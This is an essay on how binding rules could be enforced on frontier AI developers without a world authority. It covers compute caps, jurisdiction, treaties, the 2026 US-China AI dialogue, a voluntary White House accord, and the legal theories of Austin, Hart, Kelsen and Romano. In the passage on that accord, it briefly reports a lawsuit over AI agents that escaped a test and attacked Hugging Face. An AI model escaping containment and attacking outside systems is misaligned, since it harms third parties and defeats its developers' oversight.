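# Enforcing binding rules on frontier AI developers without a central sovereign authority

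## Who would be bound, by what rules, and what authority is lacking

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan a chemistry experiment, whereas older systems each did one job. Nearly all of these developers are private companies, and most have their headquarters in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or China (Alibaba and DeepSeek). Few people would dispute that these countries are the "two leading AI powers", as a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called them in a May 2026 briefing covered by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

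The companies work across many borders, renting data centres abroad and selling to customers almost everywhere. A central sovereign authority would stand above all the parties and be able to make law for them, judge them and compel them by force. Each state claims this authority on its own territory, but no body holds it for the whole world. The nearest candidate is the United Nations Security Council, which can take decisions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto those decisions.

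Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, and also the calculations those chips perform. Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. Engineers call one such operation a FLOP and give the size of a training run as the total number of FLOP. The total depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work and for how long. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and a developer might get 40 per cent of that in practice. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) then perform

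10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A hundred thousand of the same chips would finish the job in ten days. Analysts often compare facilities in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100) because chips differ in speed.

Compute matters for enforcement because it is physical. Anyone can copy the other main inputs to a model, data and algorithms. In *International law and advanced AI*, a survey of possible binding rules published by the Institute for Law & AI, Baker (2024) identifies compute as the input that states can most readily control, because officials can count, track and withhold chips.

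### Three rules a developer might face

States could regulate AI at several points. The simplest course is to ban particular harmful uses, as the European Union's AI Act does with social scoring. Baker points out that such a ban does little about a model that malfunctions, or escapes its developer's control, while someone is using it for a permitted purpose. Proposals aimed at frontier developers therefore tend to regulate the earlier stages of training and release.

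A cap on training size forbids any training run above a stated number of FLOP. That number is a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a rule applies. Thresholds can also trigger milder rules, such as a duty to notify other states before a large run or to wait for their approval. Someone has to revise thresholds from time to time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

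A duty to test before release requires the developer to run agreed safety tests and to hold back any model that fails them until the developer can show it is safe. Outsiders will find a breach of this duty harder to detect, because a company can run the tests carelessly. A company can also avoid the duty by keeping a powerful model for its own staff, where a rule about release does not apply.

A duty to admit inspectors requires the developer to give outside officials access to its data centres and records. The officials can then check the cap and the tests, though access alone does not make any model safer. A practical advantage of this duty is that inspectors can easily tell when a developer refuses them access.

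### Four steps between a rule and its enforcement

Enforcing a rule takes several separate acts. Suppose a rule caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and a company carries out a run three times that size. Someone must have made the rule, and someone must find out about the run. Someone must then decide that the run broke the rule, which the company may well contest, for instance by arguing that it trained three separate models. Finally, someone must impose the consequence, whether a fine, a loss of chips or a shutdown.

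| Step | Inside a state | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | A legislature passes a statute, and a regulator fills in details such as the threshold | Governments negotiate a treaty, which binds those that join |
| Detecting a breach | Regulators demand records and inspect premises; employees report wrongdoing | Governments report on their own developers; other states use satellites and intelligence; a treaty body sends inspectors where the host state admits them |
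| Deciding that there was a breach | A regulator or court decides, whether or not the company agrees to the proceedings | Each state judges for itself, unless the states concerned have accepted a court or treaty body |
| Imposing the consequence | Officials collect fines, seize property or close a site, with the police behind them | Other states withhold trade or cooperation; the host state acts against the developer on its territory |

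Even inside a state, no single body takes all four steps. Legislators write statutes but leave inspection and policing to others. All of these bodies, however, can act without the company's consent, and a court's ruling binds a company even if it never agreed to be judged.

Enforcement between states depends on consent much earlier and much more often than enforcement within a state. A government chooses whether to join the treaty, admit inspectors and accept a court. But other states don't need its consent to photograph its data centres from orbit or to stop selling it chips. The lack of a world government therefore leaves four gaps in authority, some larger than others.

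### Jurisdiction to make rules, to judge and to compel

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, companies and events. International lawyers divide it into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules that apply to someone. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of a state's courts to judge that person's case. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to carry out rules by compulsion, such as entering a building, seizing equipment or making an arrest.

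The three differ greatly in reach. A state may make rules for its own companies wherever they operate, and in many circumstances for foreign companies whose conduct has effects on its territory, but it may normally enforce those rules only within its own borders. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it.

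If an American company trained a model in a Norwegian data centre, Congress could pass a law covering the training run, and an American court could hear the case because the company is headquartered in the United States. But American officials could not enter the data centre and switch off the machines. Only Norway, the host state, could do that or allow it. The United States would still have considerable leverage, because it could fine the company at home, where its money and managers are.

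These kinds of jurisdiction correspond to three of the four steps: making the rule, deciding whether it was breached and imposing the consequence. The fourth step, detection, has no jurisdiction of its own. Observing a data centre from orbit requires nobody's permission, but going inside and reading the logs against the owner's will requires compulsion, and a foreign inspector needs the host state for that.

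### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty is an agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, and it normally binds only those that join it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules on the subject, a treaty imposes no obligations on a third state without that state's consent. Companies are not parties to treaties. If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, the two governments would have to apply the cap to developers such as OpenAI and Alibaba, but the companies themselves would usually have no obligations until national law imposed them.

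Countries differ in how treaty rules become binding in national law. In the Netherlands, courts can apply some treaty provisions directly. In the United Kingdom, Parliament must first pass an act. Many treaties require each party to legislate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, every member must forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the convention forbids to states, and must back the ban with criminal penalties. The convention also provides for international inspections of private chemical plants. If the owner of an American plant refuses entry, the US government can ask an American judge for a warrant authorizing the inspection.

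Baker expects a binding AI regime to follow this route. A treaty could instead place duties on companies directly, but he says this is less common and that enforcement would probably still fall mainly on states. In deep-sea mining, for example, companies that explore the international seabed hold contracts with the International Seabed Authority, but each private company also needs a sponsoring state, which must help ensure that it complies.

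When a treaty is applied through national law, a company that carries out a forbidden training run breaks the statute of the state that regulates it. That state has not necessarily broken the treaty, because international law does not usually treat a private company's acts as those of its government. The state is in breach if it failed to do what it had promised, for example if it never passed the statute, or passed it but ignored violations. Other governments therefore have to monitor both the developer and the state that is supposed to control it.

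A treaty also does not bind states that decline to join. Baker weighs a quick agreement among a few leading states against a slower one open to all. The small agreement is easier to reach, and at present it could cover most frontier AI development. But the harm from a failed model would spread beyond the members' borders, and governments with no say in the rules have less reason to respect them later. As a compromise, he suggests starting small, committing publicly to a global regime, and offering newcomers access to advanced AI systems in return for accepting the limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a comparable bargain over peaceful nuclear technology.

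### How things stood in December 2026

No treaty limits frontier AI training worldwide. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap training. If past practice is a guide, a new treaty would not arrive quickly. According to Baker, more than ten years passed between the first UN discussions of supervising nuclear material and a finished statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

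The United States and China have only a dialogue on AI. Their officials met in May 2024, but direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. A first session followed in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

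Later that month, at a summit in Washington, the two presidents made the arrangement regular by setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House fact sheet did not define "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

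It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. Before that month's summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a dialogue there would cover testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for coordination on AI safety risks but does not mention a session of the dialogue. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026),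 still described the next round as set for that month.

Whether or not it was held, the exchange would have fallen well short of a binding rule on developers. An incident channel could help with detection, but only of events that a government knows about and chooses to report. Abiri adds that such a channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and wants the two governments to turn next to what developers must do before release. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account of China's state broadcaster, the governments had yet to settle which incidents to report, how soon, and with what information. They also had yet to settle what should follow if one side fails to report, which is a small case of the wider enforcement problem.

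Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet brought together the technical, security and diplomatic capacity to produce outcomes enforceable in both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practice and advise against anything resembling an arms-control deal. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, went further in September, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan).

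No world authority exists, and the American government opposes building one. The practical question is therefore which of these four steps needs a central authority: making a rule, detecting a breach, deciding that a breach occurred, and imposing the consequence.

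## Whether a rule can bind without a sovereign

Before anyone can detect, judge or punish a breach, someone has to make the rule, and an old objection in legal philosophy is that nobody can make law for states. If law needs a sovereign, two governments that agree to cap training runs have only exchanged promises. Much of the objection's appeal comes from conflating three properties that a rule can have separately.

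### Binding, enforceable and obeyed

A rule is binding when the people it addresses have a legal duty to follow it, which lawyers call validity. It is enforceable when someone can impose a consequence on those who break it. It is obeyed when people generally do what it requires, which is most of what lawyers mean by effectiveness.

A debt can still be binding when no court will enforce it. In English law, a lender usually has six years to sue over an unpaid loan. After that, the borrower can defeat the claim by pointing to the date, but the debt still exists, so a borrower who refuses to pay is disregarding a duty.

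A gang might order a shopkeeper to pay £200 a week and break his windows when he doesn't. The gang is enforcing a rule, but the rule isn't binding, because the shopkeeper owes the gang nothing. If he keeps refusing to pay and replaces the glass each time, he isn't obeying the rule either.

People can also obey a rule that isn't legally binding. For well over a century, no American president served more than two terms, although no law set that limit and no court could have applied it. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, and the limit became legally binding only with a constitutional amendment in 1951.

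If nobody could punish the United States or China for breaking an AI treaty, the treaty would be hard to enforce, but that alone wouldn't show that it isn't law.

### Austin: no sovereign, no law

The English legal philosopher John Austin supplied one in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). It runs roughly as follows.

1. A law is a sovereign's command: a wish that the sovereign expresses, together with a threat of harm to anyone who disregards it.
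2. A sovereign is a person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else.
3. No such person or body stands above states.
4. Therefore the rules between states are not law.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise is hard to dispute while the strongest states can veto the Security Council's decisions. Austin classed the rules between states, like the rules of honour and fashion, as "positive morality" imposed by public opinion. He didn't think these rules were useless, and wrote that governments often keep them for fear of provoking other nations' hostility.

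On this theory, a treaty on frontier AI would be positive morality, while the statute Congress passed to carry it out would be law in the full sense. A developer that exceeded the cap would break American law. If Congress never passed the statute, the United States would have broken its word to other governments without breaking any law.

The companies would answer to the statute whether or not the treaty counts as law, but the label matters between states. States normally treat a treaty as binding on the country, whoever governs it, and treat a breach as grounds for a lawful response. If Austin was right, a new president who dropped the cap would face other governments' anger but no legal complaint, so a great deal depends on whether his first premise is true.

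### Hart: law is more than orders backed by threats

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked that premise in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He began with a gunman who tells a bank clerk to hand over the money or he will shoot. Hart observed that the clerk was obliged to hand it over, but nobody would say she had an obligation to. A defender of Austin can reply that a sovereign's threats, unlike the gunman's, are general and lasting, and that most people comply with them. Hart answered that these features only make the gunman's threat larger in scale. If he terrorises a whole town for ten years, the townspeople have more to fear but still have no duty to obey him.

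Much of the law also threatens nobody. English law, for example, requires two witnesses for a will. If a man makes a will with only one, the will is invalid, but he has committed no offence. Some of Austin's defenders call this invalidity a sanction. Hart replied that the law could still forbid theft if a legislature removed the penalty, but a witness requirement that had no effect on a will's validity would not be a rule at all.

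An AI treaty would need many rules of this power-conferring kind. For example, it might let a committee of member states lower the compute threshold by a two-thirds vote. If only a bare majority voted to lower it, the threshold would stay where it was. No one would have done anything punishable, and no threat would be needed to explain why the vote failed.

Hart also argued that Austin's theory has trouble explaining what happens when a ruler dies. He imagined a king, Rex, whose son gives his first order on taking the throne. Nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying the son, but the order is already law if the society accepts a rule that the eldest son succeeds. The accepted rule gives the son the authority that Austin attributed to habit. Treaties outlast governments in a similar way, through a rule that a state's obligations survive a change of leaders.

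Hart's theory centred on what it means to accept a rule. An outside observer at a road junction might learn that cars usually stop when the light turns red, and could predict the traffic well. Drivers who accept the rule see the light as a reason to stop, and criticise those who don't. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. Not everyone has to share it, and some drivers stop only for fear of a fine, but in a legal system at least the officials must treat the rules as common standards.

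Governments often show this attitude towards international law. A government accused of breaking a treaty usually disputes the facts or claims an exception, and rarely answers that treaties don't bind it. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state which defends its conduct by appealing to an exception confirms the rule. A sceptic can call this hypocrisy with some justification, but a government gains by pretending to follow a rule only if others accept that rule.

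Hart's tenth and last chapter is about international law. He divided legal rules into primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do, and secondary rules, which settle how to identify valid primary rules, how to change them, and who decides whether someone has broken them. A modern state has both kinds. International law, as Hart saw it, had no legislature, no courts with compulsory jurisdiction (the power to decide a case without the defendant's consent to that case) and no agreed general test for identifying its rules. He compared its form to the custom of a small society without officials, and called it a set of rules rather than a system.

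H.L.A. Hart thought that the rules of international law bound states, and that "morality" was the wrong name for them. States argue from precedents and treaty texts more than from conscience, and many of their rules are morally arbitrary. A treaty capping training compute, for example, would have to pick a number, though no moral principle favours 10^26 FLOP over 2 × 10^26.

Hart rejected the view, held by some theorists, that a sovereign state can be bound only by rules it has imposed on itself. He pointed out that a promise binds only if some rule already makes promises binding, and that this rule cannot itself rest on a promise. For treaties, the rule is *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". He added that a new state, such as Israel in 1948, comes under the general rules of international law at once, without being asked to consent.

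Later legal scholars such as Jeremy Waldron and Mehrdad Payandeh have argued that international law has more secondary rules than Hart acknowledged, and they seem to be right. States have long had settled procedures for making treaties, many of them written down in the 1969 Vienna Convention. Under Hart's theory, an AI treaty made by those procedures would be binding, and any committee, inspectors or tribunal it had would supply some of the secondary rules he found missing.

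One part of Hart's argument applies poorly to AI, though. He thought states could manage without central sanctions because an attack on another country is public and very risky even for a strong state. National law, by contrast, needs organised punishment because a thief can hope to go unnoticed. A developer that exceeds a training cap is more like the thief, since it might keep the run secret for months and gain a lead over its rivals. The cap would still be binding, but states would need more inspection and stronger penalties than Hart thought their other rules required.

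### Kelsen: coercion without a centre

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen agreed with Austin that law is a coercive order, a set of rules that attach acts of force to forbidden conduct, but he denied that the force must come from one source. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), he also rejected the idea that law is anyone's command, since a statute still binds people after every legislator who voted for it has died.

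Kelsen took as his model the law of early societies, which had no police or courts. When a man killed someone, the victim's relatives were entitled to kill him in return. Custom forbade the first killing and authorised the second. In Kelsen's terms, the first was a wrong and the second a sanction, which the avenger carried out for the whole community although nobody had appointed him. Such law is enforced through self-help, so its coercion is decentralised.

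Kelsen thought international law worked in the same way, with reprisal and war as its sanctions. In a reprisal, a wronged state does something to the wrongdoer that would otherwise be illegal, such as seizing its property. Kelsen argued that international law allowed war only as a response to a wrong, but he conceded that the evidence also supported the opposite reading, that states were free to go to war whenever they liked. He thought the choice between the two readings was political.

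The United Nations Charter of 1945 has since forbidden states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. States can still take reprisals without force, now called countermeasures, and can shut a rule-breaker out of the benefits of cooperation, which some scholars call outcasting. So enough decentralised coercion remains to support Kelsen's argument, although the argument can no longer rely much on war.

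Under his theory, an AI treaty needs no penalty clause to be law. General international law already permits states to respond to the breach of any treaty, so they could sanction a breach of a training cap even if the treaty never mentioned sanctions. The sanction falls on the state, however. If a government ignored a training run by one of its developers that exceeded the cap, the other parties could withhold something they owed that government, but the developer would be affected only indirectly unless national law punished it.

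The weakness of self-help is that each injured state judges its own case. If Washington believed that a Chinese company had exceeded the cap and Beijing denied it, each could regard its own measures as a lawful sanction and the other's as a new violation. Kelsen considered this a technical defect of a kind early societies also had, and he proposed setting up a court as the first step in fixing it.

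Hart objected instead to making sanctions the core of every law. He noted that fines and taxes both take money from people, but only a fine presupposes that someone has broken a rule. A treaty could tax training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or it could ban them and fine violators. A company might pay the same sum either way, but it would have done wrong only under the ban. Hart's theory accounts for this difference better, though Kelsen's is more useful for identifying where the pressure on a state would come from.

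### Romano: law as organisation

Both men looked for law in rules, whereas the Italian jurist Santi Romano, in *The Legal Order* (1918), looked for it in organisation. He argued that a social body has a legal order once it has a lasting structure of its own, with positions and powers that remain when the people holding them change. The state is one such body among many, and Romano also counted the Catholic Church and was willing to count a criminal organisation. In his view, a contract between two individuals doesn't create a legal order, because there is no organisation over and above the two of them. But he thought the community of states does have a legal order, even though it has no ruler.

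A treaty on frontier AI would therefore belong to an existing legal order from the day it took effect. If it also created a secretariat and an inspectorate, these would have their own legal order, with internal rules on who may enter a data centre and who reads the inspection reports.

Romano's theory also allows for law that companies make among themselves. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) included a pledge to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, after the White House made the first pledges public, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. The Forum has staff and has admitted new members, so it probably passes Romano's test. But its legal order is thin, because the founders gave it no power to stop a member's training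 run or fine a member for skipping a test.

Other industry bodies go further. American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams inspect and grade reactors, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. For AI, BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* distinguishes voluntary review, which may help people understand the risks, from a scheme in which independent parties can check whether companies keep their commitments. An AI industry body that provided for such checks would have a legal order with some substance.

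Whether outsiders should respect that order is a separate question. One legal order can forbid what another requires, and Romano thought each was law on its own terms. If the leading developers agreed through an industry body to delay their next models, the agreement might bind them as members and still violate American antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. Romano was describing where law exists and did not claim that all of it deserves obedience. His concept of law is wide enough to include the Church, the Mafia and a trade association, so critics are right that people cannot use it to decide what they ought to obey.

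### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page text titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company signatories were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Elon Musk (xAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (the chip maker Nvidia). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording.

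The text calls for four layers of controls and audits at every company that trains and deploys frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
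- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The page lists no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

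Austin would easily have classed the Commitment as positive morality rather than law, so Trump's own label for it is about right. For Austin, a command needs a superior who threatens harm to those who disregard it, but the president signed beside the companies and threatened no penalty for a missed audit. Trump did tell reporters that the government would "nab" people when frontier models were not used for good, and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. But he was talking about misuse, and a company could skip all four layers without anyone misusing a model.

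Kelsen's theory leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. An AI treaty without a penalty clause would still be backed by the sanctions of general international law. The Commitment has no comparable backing, because no general rule of American law authorises anyone to punish a company merely for breaking a public pledge. An American court asked to treat the Commitment as a contract would look for a bargain and definite terms, and would probably find neither in a promise of "robust" controls.

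Other laws can still attach consequences to the same conduct. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that existing laws would punish companies for neglecting security. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action under a California computer-access law over an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that advertised audits it never held might also be violating the federal ban on deceiving consumers. Duball points out that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that ban, off his list of agencies. In each case the company would answer for negligence, unlawful access or deception, and the Commitment would at most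 be evidence.

Under Hart's theory, the first of two questions is whether American officials accept any test by which the Commitment counts as law. They recognise statutes, regulations made by the proper procedure, and executive orders that rest on some legal power, and the Commitment is none of these. The signatories evidently knew this, since they wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* includes the line "It's almost like a constitution". The comparison is poor because a constitution consists largely of rules about who may make, change and apply other rules, and the only trace of such a rule in the Commitment is the promise of regular meetings.

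Hart's other question is whether the companies accept the four layers as a common standard, as drivers accept the red light. If they did, the Commitment would be a real social rule, though still not a legal one. The signatories did write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. It would be better evidence if a company criticised a rival for having no outside auditor, or apologised for its own delay, but two months is a short time to look for that. Several of the same companies have meanwhile signed another pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse reported on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A run of pledges might show that a standard is taking hold, but it might equally show that pledges are easy to make.

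The six companies together are not an institution in Romano's sense, because they have no common staff, no procedure for admitting or expelling a member, and no one with authority to decide that a signatory has fallen short. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees a path toward a self-regulation standard, but the companies have not reached one yet. Each company, however, is an institution in Romano's sense, and the four layers are instructions for creating offices inside it. Once Anthropic or Meta has set up the board committee and given it powers, an engineer who evades a control breaks a company rule and can lose her job. On Romano's theory, the Commitment could therefore produce six separate legal orders with similar rules and no legal order above them.

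This is also why it matters whom the auditors answer to. The News International reports that Representative Ro Khanna welcomed independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. His change would move the auditors out of the company's legal order and into the state's.

The Joint Commitment's lack of a penalty is a poor guide to its legal status, because governments have made both binding and non-binding undertakings without penalties. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act on security and human rights in Europe, making clear that it was not a treaty and created no legal duties. But in 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had legally bound itself by announcing publicly that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though France had named no penalty and received nothing in return. The court found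 that France had meant to bind itself, and international law gave effect to that intention. The signatories of the Joint Commitment left legal obligations for later, and no rule of American law makes what they signed legally binding. A treaty on frontier AI could also name no penalties and still be law, provided the governments that joined it meant it to bind them.

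## The principle of effectiveness: how much obedience a legal order needs

A treaty can be law without naming a penalty, but it is harder to believe that it would stay law if every government ignored it. Hans Kelsen, who thought that states themselves supply the coercion behind international law, argued in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) that a rule is valid only while it belongs to a legal order that is effective on the whole. An order is effective when people generally obey its rules and officials generally apply sanctions to those who don't. He called this requirement the principle of effectiveness.

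### A condition of validity, but not the reason for it

In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, an extract from the 1967 English translation of his *Pure Theory of Law*, Kelsen traced the legal authority that makes a hanging a lawful execution and not a murder. A court ordered the hanging, a criminal statute authorised the court to order it, and the constitution authorised the legislature to pass the statute. An older constitution may have authorised the present one, but the chain eventually reaches a first constitution that no earlier law authorised.

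At that point the lawyer can only assume that people ought to behave as the first constitution prescribes. Kelsen called this assumption, which nobody enacts, the basic norm. Lawyers make it whenever they describe a show of hands in a hall as the passing of a statute. Patrono (2014), in *Hans Kelsen*, gives the example of a driver who pays a $50 parking fine but refuses to hand $50 to a robber. The warden's authority derives from the basic norm through Parliament and the city council, while the robber has no such authority.

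For Kelsen, therefore, rules bind because of the basic norm, and effectiveness is only a necessary condition. He compared a law to a living man, who must have been born and must keep eating, although neither is the same as being alive. Likewise, someone must have made the law by the proper procedure, and the legal order it belongs to must remain effective.

A Russian exile in 1950 could have written perfectly reasoned legal opinions under the tsar's statutes, but they would have had no legal force in Moscow because the tsarist legal order had stopped working more than thirty years before. Still, people in Moscow obeying Soviet officials did not by itself show that they ought to obey. Kelsen thought a lawyer also had to presuppose a basic norm to reach that conclusion.

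Kelsen also set an upper limit on obedience. If people always did exactly what an order required, its basic norm would amount to "you ought to do what you actually do", which would not guide anyone's conduct. *Efficacy as a Condition of Validity in Kelsen's General Theory of Norms* (Burazin, 2021) explains that Kelsen held in his last book that a rule can be valid only if people can both obey and break it. A treaty that required developers to run their chips without electricity would fail this test because nobody could obey it, and one that prohibited this would fail because nobody could break it.

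### A broken rule, a disused rule and a collapsed order

A law against theft still binds a thief who gets away. Kelsen used this example to show that a rule's validity does not depend on what happens in a particular case. He added that a single rule can stay valid for a long time while nobody obeys it and no court applies it, because its validity depends on the condition of the legal order as a whole.

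His test of whether a rule is effective is also easier to meet than it sounds. As Burazin reconstructs it, a rule is effective if people always obey it or if the courts usually punish those who break it, even when nobody obeys. Motives are irrelevant, so a developer that stayed under a training cap only because it couldn't get enough chips would still count as obeying the cap.

Kelsen found disuse harder to deal with. He imagined a law punishing alcohol sales with prison, where people keep selling alcohol and the courts stop convicting them. He thought that if this lasted long enough, the law would lapse through desuetude, the legal term for long disuse. He treated desuetude as a custom that repeals the law and claimed that no legislature could prevent it.

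English judges took a different view in 1818, when they held that the right to trial by battle still existed even though nobody had fought such a trial in England for centuries. Abraham Thornton had demanded one after a jury acquitted him of murdering Mary Ashford and her brother brought a second prosecution. The brother declined to fight, and Parliament abolished the procedure the following year.

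H. L. A. Hart's theory fits this case better. *In Defense of Hart* quotes his remark that a legal system may have a "rule of obsolescence", which removes rules that have long ceased to be effective. Without one, a rule that people widely flout remains valid. Scottish courts accept such a rule for the acts of the old Scottish Parliament. Burazin adds that Kelsen never showed why every legal order must have one. A general rule of this kind would also require officials to apply the law while letting them abolish it by not applying it. Disuse seems to end a rule only where the legal order provides for that.

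Whether a treaty survives disobedience depends on consent. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not list disuse as a way for a treaty to end, because its drafters thought that parties who all abandon a treaty have agreed by their conduct to end it. If two developers broke a treaty's training cap and the other governments protested, the protests would be evidence that the parties had not abandoned the treaty.

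When a whole legal order collapses, usually because of a revolution, all its rules lose their validity at once, including those that people still follow.

### Revolution

Kelsen's example is a group that tries to replace a monarchy with a republic by force. If the attempt succeeds, and people generally follow the new rules, lawyers presuppose a new basic norm. They treat the revolutionaries' decrees as law and no longer treat the king as an authority. If the attempt fails, judges apply the old criminal law and call the same acts treason.

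Kelsen used "revolution" to mean any change of constitution by a route that the old constitution did not provide. It need not involve violence, and a coup by serving ministers counts. New rulers usually keep most of the old statutes. Kelsen held that these become new laws with the old content, because their validity now comes from the new constitution, so he thought people were wrong to describe them as remaining in force. If a government that had capped training runs fell to a coup and the new rulers kept the cap, developers would on this view be obeying a new law, though they might notice no change.

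In 1958, less than three weeks after a coup, Pakistan's Supreme Court relied on Kelsen's theory in *State v Dosso* to hold that a successful revolution makes law. The court overruled that decision in *Asma Jilani* in 1972, objecting that the earlier judges had treated a theory about law as a legal rule.

The later court had a good point. Nobody could know after three weeks whether the new order would last, and a favourable ruling from the country's highest court would itself help it last. Kelsen's principle describes what lawyers assume once a struggle is over, so it is much less useful to a judge who must decide during one.

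### Which government counts as a state's government

Kelsen thought the principle was also a rule of positive international law, meaning law that states have made. Under this rule, whoever has established effective control of a country is its legitimate government, and the coercive order that government maintains is the country's law.

The Tinoco arbitration of 1923 is a standard illustration. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917, in breach of its constitution, and ruled for about two years. The next government annulled contracts he had made, and Britain brought claims for the British companies affected. Costa Rica pointed out that Britain had never recognised Tinoco. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco's regime had nevertheless been the government, because it had actually governed, and that its acts could bind the country afterwards.

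A similar rule would protect an AI treaty. If a government took power in a coup and then joined the treaty, its successors could not escape the cap merely by arguing that the government had come to power illegally.

Other states do not always accept whoever controls a country as its legitimate government, though. The Haitian army removed President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991 and ran the country for three years, but the United Nations continued to treat his government as the legitimate one. Kelsen's rule describes what states normally do, but they sometimes depart from it when they strongly disapprove of how a government came to power.

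If this rule of international law authorises every effective government to make law, Kelsen's theory needs a basic norm only for international law, rather than one for each national constitution. American and Chinese statutes on AI would then belong to a single worldwide legal order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* calls this a "rather uncomfortable conclusion". According to Patrono, Kelsen considered it a political choice whether to put international or national law at the top. Whichever is chosen, an American judge hearing a case about a training cap would treat the US Constitution as the highest authority.

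### Three doctrines that share the name

Lawyers also use "effectiveness" for three doctrines that do not make the validity of law depend on obedience.

Under the principle of effectiveness in treaty interpretation, an interpreter should prefer a reading that gives every term some effect over one that leaves a term with none. The International Court of Justice used this doctrine in 1994, when it read a 1955 treaty as fixing the whole boundary between Libya and Chad. If an AI treaty required governments to report "large" training runs, and one government claimed that it alone could decide which of its runs were large, a tribunal could reject that reading because it would make the duty meaningless. The doctrine helps establish what a treaty requires, whether or not anyone has complied.

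The European Union's doctrine of effectiveness concerns remedies. People usually claim their EU rights in national courts, which follow their own procedures, but those procedures must not make the rights practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise. In an early case, *Rewe* (1976), importers of French apples sought a refund of unlawful inspection charges, and the European Court of Justice accepted that a country may set a reasonable deadline for such claims. A two-day deadline would presumably have failed. Under this doctrine the right is already valid, and courts decide whether national law gives people a fair chance to use it.

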